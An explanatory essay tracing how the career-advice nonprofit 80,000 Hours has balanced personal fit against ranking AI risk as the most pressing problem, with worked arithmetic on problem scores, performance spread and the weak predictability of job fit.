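# How 80,000 Hours has balanced personal fit against ranking AI risk as the top problem

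## How did personal fit enter 80,000 Hours' career advice?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them.

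80,000 Hours advises readers to work on a pressing problem and to find a job with good personal fit, and the two can conflict. A problem is a global issue that a person can work on, such as global health or climate change (older pages mostly say "cause"). 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person could do on each, and it puts AI risk first. AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Good personal fit loosely means a good chance of excelling in a job. The EA Forum's *Personal fit*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines fit more exactly as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. Someone who would get twice as much done as the typical candidate has a fit of two. A reader with a fit of two as a teacher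 and one half as an AI researcher would have to choose between the job that suits them better and the problem ranked first.

The idea of ranking problems came almost directly from the founders' first thoughts about charity. Personal fit took about three years longer to become central, and much of the push for it came from someone outside the organisation.

### A talk about careers and a message about bankers

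As an undergraduate, Todd heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that the best charities may do a thousand times as much good per pound as others. In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd said he and his friends concluded that careers presumably differ as much, if only because a person can choose to work for a better charity. This reasoning considered differences between jobs but not between the people doing them.

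MacAskill was also planning a talk on the subject, so he and Todd wrote one together and gave it in February 2011 to about 20 people. In the first half, MacAskill argued for earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In the second, Todd discussed how research, government or advocacy might do even more good, but by his own account nobody remembered that part. Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020) recount in *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* that about six people in the room went on to make big changes to their careers. Some listeners suggested starting an organisation, and a group of volunteers did so over the summer.

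80,000 Hours launched to the wider public that November, when MacAskill appeared on BBC radio's *Today* programme. MacAskill set out the argument in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a blog post for the Uehiro Centre, an ethics centre at Oxford. A banker who gives away half of a large income can pay for several charity workers. If the banker had taken a charity job instead, much of the good would have happened anyway, because someone similar would otherwise have done that job. Donations can also go wherever they do the most good, which matters a great deal if some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others.

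A reader named Tim raised the objection from personal fit in the comments under that post. He wrote that its premise treats one person's efforts as much the same as another's, when he might be a far better aid worker than banker. A member of 80,000 Hours who signed as Ben called this a very important point and answered with an example. Suppose Ben could raise funds for Oxfam on £30,000 a year, or become a management consultant and soon earn £100,000. As a consultant, he could live on £30,000 and spend the other £70,000 on hiring a much better fundraiser. He made exceptions for people with especially valuable skills or no talent for earning. This is a good reply because a donor can pay for someone with better fit to do the work, but it assumes that Ben would do well as a consultant, which also depends on fit.

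The press liked the banker example, and for years many people thought that 80,000 Hours recommended only earning to give. In 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, staff list this among their errors and write that they had always thought only a minority should take that path. When Todd graduated in 2012, he had an offer from an investment firm and was also considering a PhD in climate economics. He chose 80,000 Hours instead, mainly because he reasoned that persuading even one other person into a high-impact career would match what he could do alone. Personal fit also influenced the decision. By Todd's account in 80,000 Hours' oral history, a friend called Matt could earn more than he could, while Todd seemed the better fit for running a new organisation. Matt went to the trading firm Jane Street and became an early donor. The founders were therefore already considering personal fit a year before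 they published a method for comparing careers that left it out.

### The framework of July 2013

Paid staff started full-time work in July 2012, and at first they tried to combine campaigning, community building, research and one-to-one coaching. 80,000 Hours' *Our strategic review May 2014* (2014) describes how they narrowed this down. By the end of 2012 they had stopped presenting themselves as a campaign for ideas like earning to give and begun to offer a service. Over the next six months they cut back on community building to concentrate on research and coaching, and they chose what to research based on the questions that came up in coaching. When they tested the coaching in 2013, 56% of 18 people who received an in-depth case study shifted their confidence in some career option by more than 20%, the staff's threshold for a significant change of plan.

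Todd published 80,000 Hours' first framework for comparing careers, *How to assess the impact of a career*, in July 2013, after he and his colleagues had talked with around 100 people about their choices. He judged careers on their immediate impact and on the career capital they build. He calculated immediate impact by multiplying a person's contribution, meaning the influence, money or direct work that a career makes available, by the effectiveness of the cause. Career capital meant the skills, connections and credentials that put a person in a better position to have an impact later. For people starting out, Todd thought career capital probably mattered several times more than immediate impact, since most careers peak only after about 20 years and people are very likely to change their minds about which cause is most important.

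Personal fit is missing. The closest thing to it is a remark that the right balance between network, skills and credentials depends on the individual.

80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework* later explained why the first version left out personal fit. That version compared career paths in the abstract, so it needed only career capital and what the staff came to call role impact, meaning the good that a job lets an average holder do directly, including through the problem it addresses. That makes sense, since anyone comparing medicine with banking for a typical entrant is already assuming average fit. The staff added personal fit when they extended the framework to individuals' decisions. They also added exploration value, which is how much a job would teach someone about which options are best for them in the long run. They had at least planned these additions by May 2014, when the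 80,000 Hours review listed fit and "discovery value" among six criteria for the next version. In 80,000 Hours' *Framework worksheet*, a form for scoring options under the extended framework, fit is both a separate factor and one of four questions about a cause, alongside the scale, neglectedness and tractability that the organisation used to score problems.

The explanation of the framework is undated, but it seems most likely to date from late 2014 or the first half of 2015. Staff took down their old career guide in September 2013 and went about a year without a replacement. In the explanation, they describe how their views changed "in the last year" and credit conversations with Holden Karnofsky, whose two long interviews on the subject took place in January and August 2014. They also still list exploration value, which they had dropped as confusing by the time of 80,000 Hours' *What should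 you look for in a job?*.

### Karnofsky's case

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, and was by then also working on the project that became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had made the core of his argument to 80,000 Hours before the first framework existed. In *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell*, which 80,000 Hours published in April 2013, he suggested thinking of impact as how good you are at a job multiplied by the good that each unit of your efficiency does. He thought people could estimate the first factor far better than the second. Selling tobacco clearly does less good than raising money for a great charity, but he considered it nearly unanswerable whether a software job does more good than nonprofit fundraising, and thought the time was better spent asking which of them suits you. Todd's framework, three months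 later, included only the second factor.

Karnofsky returned to the subject in January 2014, first in a conference call with members of the effective altruism community and then in a long interview with Todd, which 80,000 Hours published that October. In his summary of the call, *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that the staff of 80,000 Hours had thought about careers far more than he had. He tailored his advice to the people on the call, most of whom were early in their careers and convinced that they could succeed at many things, and told them to put more weight on the question "What can I succeed at?" than on choosing a cause.

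In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, Karnofsky made the case in more detail. He defined fit as the chance that you will eventually excel in a role if you work hard at it. Passion helps predict that, but he gave it limited weight because too much talk of passion sends too many people into the arts.

His first argument was that people get feedback on their personal fit but not on their impact. Someone who tries a job soon learns whether they could become obsessed with it and great at it, so they can improve their fit from one job to the next.

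Next, he argued that people get locked into roles much more than into causes. A great salesperson at a tobacco company can become a charity fundraiser, but would struggle to become equally great at a different skill. The most important cause may also change within ten years, so someone who spends that time getting good at something can then choose a cause with better information. The sales example favours his argument because sales skills are useful in so many causes. A researcher with ten years in one specialised field would find it harder to switch, because choosing a role like that is partly choosing a cause.

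The boldest part of Karnofsky's argument was about extreme success. He thinks most impact, in business and science as much as in charity, comes from a few "home runs", usually by people at the top of their field, who notice things that others in the same place miss. If so, a person's chance of becoming one of those few may account for most of the good they can expect to do. His examples were Norman Borlaug, an agricultural researcher whose field few people would have picked in advance as the most important cause, and Facebook, which succeeded after others had tried social networking and failed. Both examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often people who excel in an unpromising field achieve much. They do support the narrower point that forecasts made at the start of a career would have missed a lot.

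Being good at a job also brings status, contacts, faster learning and better offers. This argument fitted most easily with what 80,000 Hours already believed. Todd had been telling readers to build career capital, and Karnofsky argued that people who excel build more of it, whatever the job.

### Todd's objections

Todd pushed back several times. He asked whether someone could pick a promising, neglected area and have a better chance of reaching the top there. Karnofsky replied that careers mostly do not divide up by cause, and that choosing one on that basis "doesn't seem like a great idea to me". Todd then pointed out that networks do depend on cause, because a person would get to know very different people in a few years at GiveWell, a consulting firm or an art gallery. Karnofsky answered that good work at a high-status organisation produces a good network, and that GiveWell had introduced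 him to people in many industries. His answer was about how good the network is, but Todd had asked who would be in it, which seems more important for anyone who hopes to move into a small field later.

Todd's next objection came from his own life. He had been choosing between three options, seemed able to get good at any of them, and had not found it helpful to ask which he would be best at. Karnofsky asked whether he would have decided better if he had known more about the day-to-day work. Todd said no, because he had tried all three. He added that the best-established predictors of success at work, such as IQ and conscientiousness, are general, which suggests that able people may do well in many roles. Karnofsky suspected that general traits are simply easier to study. When Todd returned to the point, Karnofsky replied that people with high hopes for their impact should look for the job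 where they could become a star, not just one they would be good at. The two never settled how often a capable graduate can tell those jobs apart, and the strength of the case for personal fit among generally able people depends on it.

Todd's most successful objection was that people who optimise for fit early on may never discover something better, because they only know they are good at things they have already done. He proposed weighing fit together with discovery, useful skills and plausibly good options. Karnofsky basically agreed, especially about discovery and skills. He clarified that by fit he meant a path that could realistically lead to "superstardom" after years of persistence, more than a job someone performs well in today.

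### Fit against the effectiveness of a cause

They met again in August 2014 to discuss whether Open Philanthropy's list of promising causes for donors should also guide people choosing jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* lists as a key point that personal fit "may often overwhelm" considerations about how effective a cause is in general. Karnofsky reviewed the text before publication, but his claim in the conversation itself is narrower. He doubted that the difference between good causes that few people work on and good causes that are already crowded was enough to dwarf fit, but he did not say that fit could make up for a bad cause.

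His reasons came largely from the difference between money and people. He said donors look for neglected areas because money is a blunt tool, while a talented person can still advance a crowded field. He therefore thought it would be odd to tell someone that climate change or energy was a poor career choice just because it ranked low for a philanthropist. The neglected causes on his list also tended to be short of money, which made jobs in them hard to get. Todd agreed that donors and job seekers would sometimes favour different causes, but he expected Open Philanthropy's list to be good for both, since a neglected cause tends to be short of everything. He also said that in practice there was no better guide. Neither of the 2014 interviews mentions AI risk by name.

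80,000 Hours accepted much of Karnofsky's advice. In the part of *Our mistakes* that covers June 2014 to April 2015, staff admitted that they had not emphasised fit enough. They had underestimated its importance, and by rarely mentioning it they had made it seem even less important than they had believed. But they did not adopt the order of steps Karnofsky proposed in 2013, which was to start from what you are good at and then use social impact to narrow the list. The explanation of 80,000 Hours' framework described people first narrowing their options to those that look plausibly good on role impact, career capital and exploration value, which they can mostly research in advance, and then spending years learning about fit. This is why, staff wrote, fit "often ends up as the most important consideration". They now gave it more weight at every stage of a career because they had become more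 aware of its indirect benefits, "largely due to discussions with Holden Karnofsky".

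## How did AI risk reach the top of the list, and by how much?

80,000 Hours did not always rank AI risk first. In an undated early list, *Which cause is most effective?*, staff rated eleven problems from one to five on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Research into priorities came first, promoting effective altruism second and global catastrophic risks third. AI appeared only within the third entry, as one of several new technologies that might cause a catastrophe. Staff gave that entry five out of five for uncrowdedness but two for tractability, because they were so unsure which interventions would work. They also warned that the ratings did not correspond to any scale, so readers could not tell whether the first problem was twice as good to work on as the sixth or a thousand times as good.

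### How the scoring worked

Staff later rewrote the method so that each score stood for a quantity. 80,000 Hours credited Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in particular for help with the design. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, staff split the good that one more person could do into three parts:

good done per extra person = scale × solvability × neglectedness

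Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem, since one more person adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000.

Problems differ so much on these measures that staff used logarithmic scales, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so staff could add the three scores. If the scores are right, a problem with four more points than another is 100 times as good to work on.

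In 2017 Robert Wiblin, in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, gave AI risk these scores:

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | 1% to 10% chance of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |

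The total is 27. For example, if the risk is 3%, roughly the middle of Wiblin's range on a logarithmic scale, doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of it, or 0.03 percentage points. Wiblin thought that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem, so doubling the effort would take about 100 more. Each would reduce the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 300,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

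A chance that small can only rank first if the catastrophe would be enormous, and staff judged scale mainly by the effect on future generations. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but far worse if everyone who might live later counts too, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

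According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on the movement's ideas, the 2016 scores put AI risk first of ten problems and made it over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, which came last. A factor of a thousand is six points, so health would have scored about 20 if AI risk already had its 27. Much of the gap seems to come from neglectedness. Staff put global health spending at about $300 billion a year, which scores zero for neglectedness, while AI risk scores 8. That eight-point difference is a factor of 10,000, so health must have scored higher than AI risk on the other criteria combined, presumably because cheap, effective treatments already exist.

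The comparison also requires weighing extinction against illness. The scoring table treats a one-point cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Staff call such trade-offs extremely uncertain and admit they don't fully explain how they set them. Valuing the cut in extinction risk a thousand times less would eliminate almost all of AI's lead over health.

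Staff had other reservations about the scores. A narrow problem tends to beat a broad one, so malaria looks more pressing than global health, and anyone with a favourite could improve its score by redefining it. Adding three rough numbers also makes the total rougher still. They therefore treated a gap of three points or fewer as a close call and had reasonable confidence only from four points up. Three points is a factor of about 30, so even a calculated thirtyfold advantage did not settle the matter for them. (They also offered readers an optional extra score for personal fit, on the same scale.)

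80,000 Hours has since stopped publishing scores. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained in an EA Forum thread, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, that staff weren't really basing their views on the calculations and that the scores looked more precise than they were. Koehler now surveys staff and outside advisers, starts from the previous list and makes the final decision. Dropping the scores is more honest about how rough the ranking is, but it leaves readers without an official estimate of how far AI risk is ahead of the next problem.

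### Four profiles of AI risk

AI risk has ranked first since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Since then, the staff have published several versions of their problem profile on AI risk, and their views on how urgent it is and who should work on it have changed considerably.

80,000 Hours announced its first profile of AI risk in April 2016, in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. It saw a significant chance that people would build machines smarter than themselves this century, and it estimated that funding for research into the risk was well under $10 million a year. The main way to help was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics, which few readers could do.

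Wiblin was more specific about timing in 2017. Based on surveys of computer scientists, he thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and compared preparing for it to buying fire insurance. The field was shorter of researchers than of money, so he most wanted people who could complete a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or something similar. He told readers who worried about AI but thought their skills lay elsewhere that they were probably right about maths-heavy research, but that around half the staff of a research organisation do other work, such as management, events or accounting. He considered earning to give a reasonable option for people who suited none of these roles. This is a good answer to someone who has ruled out AI only because they can't do the maths, but with fewer than 100 people in the field, there can't have been many of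 those other jobs.

In *Best problems to work on?*, a transhumanist blogger plotted the scores in three dimensions but ranked the threats to humanity's survival differently, with nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. The blogger added that AI might come first for research groups that could make it less neglected.

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, by Benjamin Hilton, was 80,000 Hours' longest profile when it was published in August 2022. Hilton put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, but noted that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5% and others well over 50%. About 300 people were working directly on the problem, though the number could have been anywhere from 100 to 1,500. Hilton concluded that AI might be the world's most pressing problem and the best one to work on "for those who are well-placed to contribute".

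A commenter, Sjlver, asked whether safety research might make things worse, for instance by making AI reliable enough for companies to use sooner. Koehler, answering for Hilton, agreed that it is hard to tell what will help, and that this makes the problem less tractable and counts against a career in it, but did not consider it decisive. Koehler argued that people who try to make AI safer should succeed on average, even if some do harm by mistake. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but it gives little reassurance to someone considering a particular job.

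In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published on 24 February, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) based the case for urgency on automation. Qureshi argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, could take over research, including AI research, and so change the world within decades or less. Qureshi considered AGI plausible within ten years and thought that even a 10% chance of such rapid change would justify preparing for it, but accepted that doubts about the speed make it harder to weigh AI risk against a problem like factory farming. Qureshi's closing advice, which depended on personal fit, was that not everyone should drop what they are doing, but that if readers can find an AI job that "really suits" them, there is a very good chance that it's the best thing they could do.

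Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people now work on the most important risks from AGI. On the old scoring table, growth from 100 people to about 3,000 would lower AI risk's neglectedness score by three points, a factor of about 30. Hilton's 10% estimate would add back one point. The staff's case now relies more on how soon AGI might arrive, which the old method didn't score separately.

### From 10,000 times to 1,000

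The further apart problems are, the more a career choice should depend on their ranking. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* argues that the gaps are huge. Staff estimate that problems can differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and in neglect by just as much. Neglect matters this much because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. If returns diminish logarithmically, as staff believe they roughly do, the 100th person on a problem achieves about 100 times as much as the 10,000th. The biggest problems are often also the most neglected, and differences in tractability don't seem to cancel this out. Multiplying the differences in size and neglect gives a gap of over 10,000 times between the best problems and the worst.

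Staff do not accept that figure and suggest acting as if the gap were more like 1,000 times. For example, they estimate that moving from a typical social issue in a rich country to global poverty might multiply a person's impact by 10 to 100, and that moving from global poverty to existential risk might multiply it by another 10 to 100. Together, the two steps would multiply impact by 100 to 10,000, with 1,000 in the middle.

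The thousandfold gap is between existential risks and problems like education in a rich country. The gap between existential risks and global poverty is only 10- to 100-fold, much smaller than the gap the 2016 scores implied between AI risk and health in poor countries. For a reader choosing between two problems on the list, the 10- to 100-fold figure is the relevant one.

One reason staff gave in the scoring article for not believing in gaps of 10,000 times was that a very high score may be a mistake. This reason is strong because the top result in a set of rough estimates has probably benefited from some of the errors. That had happened with the data on health treatments that led Todd to start 80,000 Hours. He and his colleagues write in the 80,000 Hours guide that mistakes in the original analysis had exaggerated the best result, although the top treatments stayed at the top after corrections.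 Estimates of AI risk are probably less reliable, since nobody can run a trial to check them. But allowing for such errors only narrows the gap, and gives no reason to rank any particular problem above AI.

Staff also argued that the future is so unpredictable that work on a problem that doesn't look pressing could turn out to be very useful. This limits how much better work on one problem can be than work on another. If a year of work on global health happened to reduce existential risk 1% as much as a year of direct work on that risk, existential risk work could be at most 100 times as good, however high its score. But nobody knows how large these side effects are, and some could be harmful.

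A tenfold cut for something as speculative as AI risk looks modest, given how far estimates can fall even in global health, where the data are good. *The world's biggest problems*, from the previous edition of 80,000 Hours' guide, calculates that a career at an excellent global health charity might improve health as much as 300 careers in a rich country's health system. But after allowing for economic benefits and other corrections, it estimates that global health is over 20 times better than a typical US social programme.

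The staff's appeal to common sense is harder to assess. It is a fair reason to doubt a gap of 10,000 times, but it doesn't favour 1,000 over 100. Staff acknowledge that the final figure is a judgement. Even a gap of 100 times would make the choice of problem more important than most career decisions for someone who could contribute equally to either problem.

### The 2025 shift to AGI

80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and wanted to influence it before governments settled on laws and norms. They kept their existing articles and podcasts online, but said they might do less to promote those on other problems. The job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, but with a higher bar for inclusion. Staff would do little or no new research on careers in other areas, except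 where those areas affect how AI goes, as biosecurity does. They repeated that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, and referred readers to other advisers such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

When 80,000 Hours posted the decision on the EA Forum, a commenter addressed as Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky worried that promising people would find it harder to get into other fields. Rocky argued that the old 80,000 Hours could help people find high-impact careers even if they weren't ready to accept one particular view of the world, and that newer projects could not quickly replace its thirteen years of work and trust. The commenter added that even if AGI was five years away, the world would still need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work. Rocky wanted staff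 to launch the AI project under another name and keep at least a small version of the original.

A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site did not reflect how urgent the organisation thought AI was. The staff member agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained very important, and that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its traditional audience by narrowing its focus. They added that the career guide would stay up and that readers who doubted the case for prioritising AI could still use the older material.

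This answer is reasonable for people who need general career advice or help choosing between problems. It is less helpful to someone who accepts the ranking but would be much better at working on, say, global health. That person needs up-to-date information about jobs and employers, and in 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, staff concede that even their views on problems unrelated to AI are unlikely to stay current.

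In June, 80,000 Hours added to its list the danger that small groups could use AI to seize power. Staff wrote in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that this might be even more important to work on than AI takeover. They also removed both research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism, the top two entries on the early list, because these were hard to compare with the problems they were meant to help solve.

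By January 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second, according to the copy of its list in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). Engineered pandemics came next, followed by a group of emerging challenges that mostly involve AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. The rest of the list was great power war, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

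Staff also say that factory farming and global health would move up the list for someone who rejected their views on AGI, catastrophic risks, future generations and uncertain bets. If that person also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. Staff think someone who cared only about people alive today could still plausibly put AI risk and pandemics on top if AGI might arrive as soon as 2030. They have since become a little less confident of that date. In a note added to the April 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours now gives more probability to AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, with less than half on either.

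## What happens when fit and the ranking point to different jobs?

80,000 Hours answers this with a multiplication. In *Personal fit*, an article he wrote for the site in September 2021, Todd gave the formula:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

If a typical person would do 10 units of good in a job, someone with a personal fit of 2 would do 20, and someone with a fit of 0.5 would do 5. Todd used the same formula for career capital, so good fit also helps people do more good later in their careers.

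80,000 Hours staff also use a version with three factors, because a job's average impact depends on both the problem and what the job lets people do about it. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* lists the factors as how pressing the problem is, how large a contribution the path allows, and fit. The *Starter guide* splits the contribution into the effectiveness of the solution and the resources a person can bring to it, which makes four factors. The factors multiply, so a path that is twice as good on all four does 16 times as much good. Staff therefore warn in *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* that a score near zero on one factor cancels most of the benefit of high scores on the others.

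In principle, this settles any conflict. If an AI job does ten times as much good as a global health job when a typical person does it, a person should take the AI job unless they fit the global health job more than ten times better. Few people know these numbers, so Todd kept the earlier framework's rule of thumb of shortlisting some high-impact paths and then choosing between them by fit.

The rule explains how staff can call the problem the biggest driver of impact and still tell people to choose by fit. Making a shortlist removes most of the variation between problems. If a typical person would do about the same amount of good in any of the remaining jobs, fit is the main difference left, and it would determine which job to choose even if it varied far less than problems do.

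But this means people apply the ranking before they consider fit. Suppose someone follows Todd's rule and keeps only jobs within a factor of three of the best. They would drop a job that does a tenth as much good on average, even if it would suit them 20 times better and they should take it by Todd's own formula. A strict shortlist is safe only if differences in fit are rarely larger than the cutoff.

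Todd allowed exceptions. He wrote that a job in someone's "second tier for impact" can be worth taking if it suits them better. He also gave the example of Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model who used her social media following to promote nuclear energy. How often such exceptions are justified depends on how much fit varies.

### How large a gap can fit make up for?

Todd gives the example of someone who expects to be average in one job and in the top 30% in another. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, the second job is better unless an average worker in the first does more than twice as much good as an average worker in the second.

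Todd also quoted a study of expert performance in which the top 10% of people made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made only 15%. He did not take the arithmetic further, but it follows that people in the top tenth contribute five times the mean on average, and people in the bottom half 0.3 times. Someone who would be in the top tenth in global health and average in AI should choose global health if AI is twice as pressing, and AI if it is ten times as pressing. If they would be in the bottom half in AI, their fit for global health is about 17 times better, which outweighs a tenfold difference in how pressing the problems are but not a hundredfold one.

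These figures come from fields where success is very uneven. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Todd and the researcher Max Daniel review the evidence more widely and report that fields differ enormously in how uneven success is. The top 1% of companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator account for over 80% of the total value. Among scientists, the most-cited tenth receive 34% of citations, or 3.4 times the average each.

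For ordinary jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, Daniel and Todd put the top tenth's share of output at 27% to 31%, which 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) rounds to a quarter. This looks like a mistake, because a share that large would require the top tenth to average about three times the mean, and in the same document a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook. Their reported spread implies a share of 13% to 16%, almost exactly half the published figure. The top tenth in these jobs would then produce only 1.3 to 1.6 times the average, so fit could not make up for even a twofold gap between problems.

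Todd also suggested that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could increase a person's expected output several-fold. But in the review's own data, a scientist at the 90th percentile for career citations has only about 1.5 times as many as one at the 80th.

Some of the difference between people also comes from luck, which nobody can plan for. One model that Daniel and Todd cite separates scientists' ability from the luck of individual papers. In that model, the most able 10% of scientists can expect about 2.1 times the average citations per paper, and luck varies more than ability does. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum summary wrote that a novelist who stays on the bestseller list 25 times longer than another is probably only a little more talented, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales.

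There are still reasons to expect large differences that people can partly foresee. In a job with many steps that all have to go right, small advantages compound. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish nearly three times as often as someone who manages 90%. Daniel and Todd think that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can spread widely, but the review left them a little less confident of this.

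80,000 Hours' scoring article gives another estimate of how much fit can matter. Its optional score for personal fit runs from zero for an actively bad fit, through two for a reasonable fit, to four for a potential world leader. The score uses the same logarithmic scale as the article's other scores, so fit can change the result by a factor of 100 at most. That could reverse the 10- to 100-fold gap that staff see between existential risks and global poverty only for someone with very different prospects in the two fields, and it could never reverse the thousandfold gap between existential risks and a typical social issue in a rich country.

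At the bottom of the scale, these scores oddly imply that a potential world leader in education who would be actively bad at AI work should still choose AI, and would do ten times more good there. Yet staff write in the same article that someone who finds an area totally demotivating will have almost no impact in it. Very poor fit can reduce a job's impact to nothing, even though there is a limit to how much excellent fit can multiply it.

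The conflict is sometimes avoidable because the ranking is of problems, and people can work on the same problem in different jobs, some of which may fit them better. Staff point out that someone who cares about global health could work in poor countries, do biomedical research or go into politics. 80,000 Hours also describes Clíodhna, who worked in health policy and moved to the overlap between AI and health after learning about AI risk.

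### A senior job against a junior one

80,000 Hours staff once advised someone who could take a senior position in international development policy or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. They estimated that the person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior job, which was also a better fit, and they recommended development over AI. They give no figure for how much better the fit was or how much more pressing they thought AI was. The table below compares the two jobs under three assumptions about how much more pressing AI is, first with equal fit and then with a fit twice as good in development.

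| AI is more pressing by | Better option with equal fit | Better option with twice the fit in development |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Development, by 10 times | Development, by 20 times |
| 100 times | Neither | Development, by 2 times |
| 1,000 times | AI, by 10 times | AI, by 5 times |

The recommendation holds across the staff's range of estimates, which rate existential risk 10 to 100 times above global poverty. Fit affects the choice only at the top of that range, where the two jobs would otherwise be tied. The recommendation depends mostly on seniority, which is part of the contribution a job allows, because any competent person in the senior post would have far more influence than a new recruit elsewhere.

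Seniority also changes over time. Suppose the person had 30 years left to work and needed ten of them to reach an equally senior post in technology policy. Over the whole period, they would contribute about two-thirds as much there as in development, instead of a hundredth. Even if AI were only ten times as pressing, working on it would then do more than six times as much good. This assumes that they would be promoted, which is less likely with a poor fit, and that work on AI in ten years will be as useful as work today, which people who expect AGI sooner will doubt. Even so, comparing starting positions favours whatever someone already does. In the same article, staff similarly write that switching to a more pressing problem can easily be worth retraining or taking a more junior role.

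### How well can people predict their fit?

All these calculations assume that people know how good they would be at each job. In *Personal fit*, Todd wrote that the best predictors have a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.65 with job performance, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect prediction. *How to find the right career for you*, 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, lists the structured interview as the best method, with a correlation of 0.42.

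The new figure is lower because it comes from *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which found that psychologists had been correcting their data too much. Employers only see how well the people they hire perform. If they hire on a test, those people all have fairly high scores, which makes the test look less useful than it was among all the applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on that test, so a large adjustment made no sense.

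In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress that results also vary between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation for structured interviews is probably below 0.18. Combining methods helps, with an average correlation of 0.47 across combinations of up to five common ones.

A correlation of 0.42 gives a weak forecast. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* explains a formula, based on work from 1939, for the chance that someone who looks promising will succeed. By this formula, if the best single test has a correlation of 0.42, someone it places in the top tenth has about a 28% chance of ending up there and about a 21% chance of ending up in the bottom half. With the older correlation of 0.65, the chance of reaching the top tenth would be 43%.

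In the study of expert performance, people in the top tenth produced five times the average. Someone who is only forecast to be in the top tenth should expect to produce roughly 1.9 times the average if the correlation between forecast and performance is 0.42, or 2.6 times if it is 0.65. By these rough estimates, a promising forecast would about double someone's expected impact, which is too little to justify choosing a problem that is ten times less pressing.

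Forecasts over a whole career are probably worse, since the studies cover only the first couple of years in a job. Fit can also depend on the workplace. The 80,000 Hours guide cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm. On the other hand, people who apply for a job have already judged themselves reasonably suited to it, so tests would probably distinguish better among people in general than among applicants.

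Weak forecasts are also a reason not to give up on a top problem too early. 80,000 Hours notes that people are often tempted by a second-tier problem because it seems easier to enter, and advises them to test their fit with the top-tier one first if it might offer ten times the impact. Suppose the second-tier job would do one unit of good for certain, while the top-tier job would do ten if it suited the person and none if it did not. With only a one in five chance of a good fit, someone who tries the top-tier job and falls back on the second-tier one if necessary can expect to do 2.8 units of good. A six-month trial would take just over 1% of a 40-year career. People can misjudge their fit even after a trial, and the second-tier job may be gone by then, but the expected gain is large enough to justify the trial despite some risk of both.

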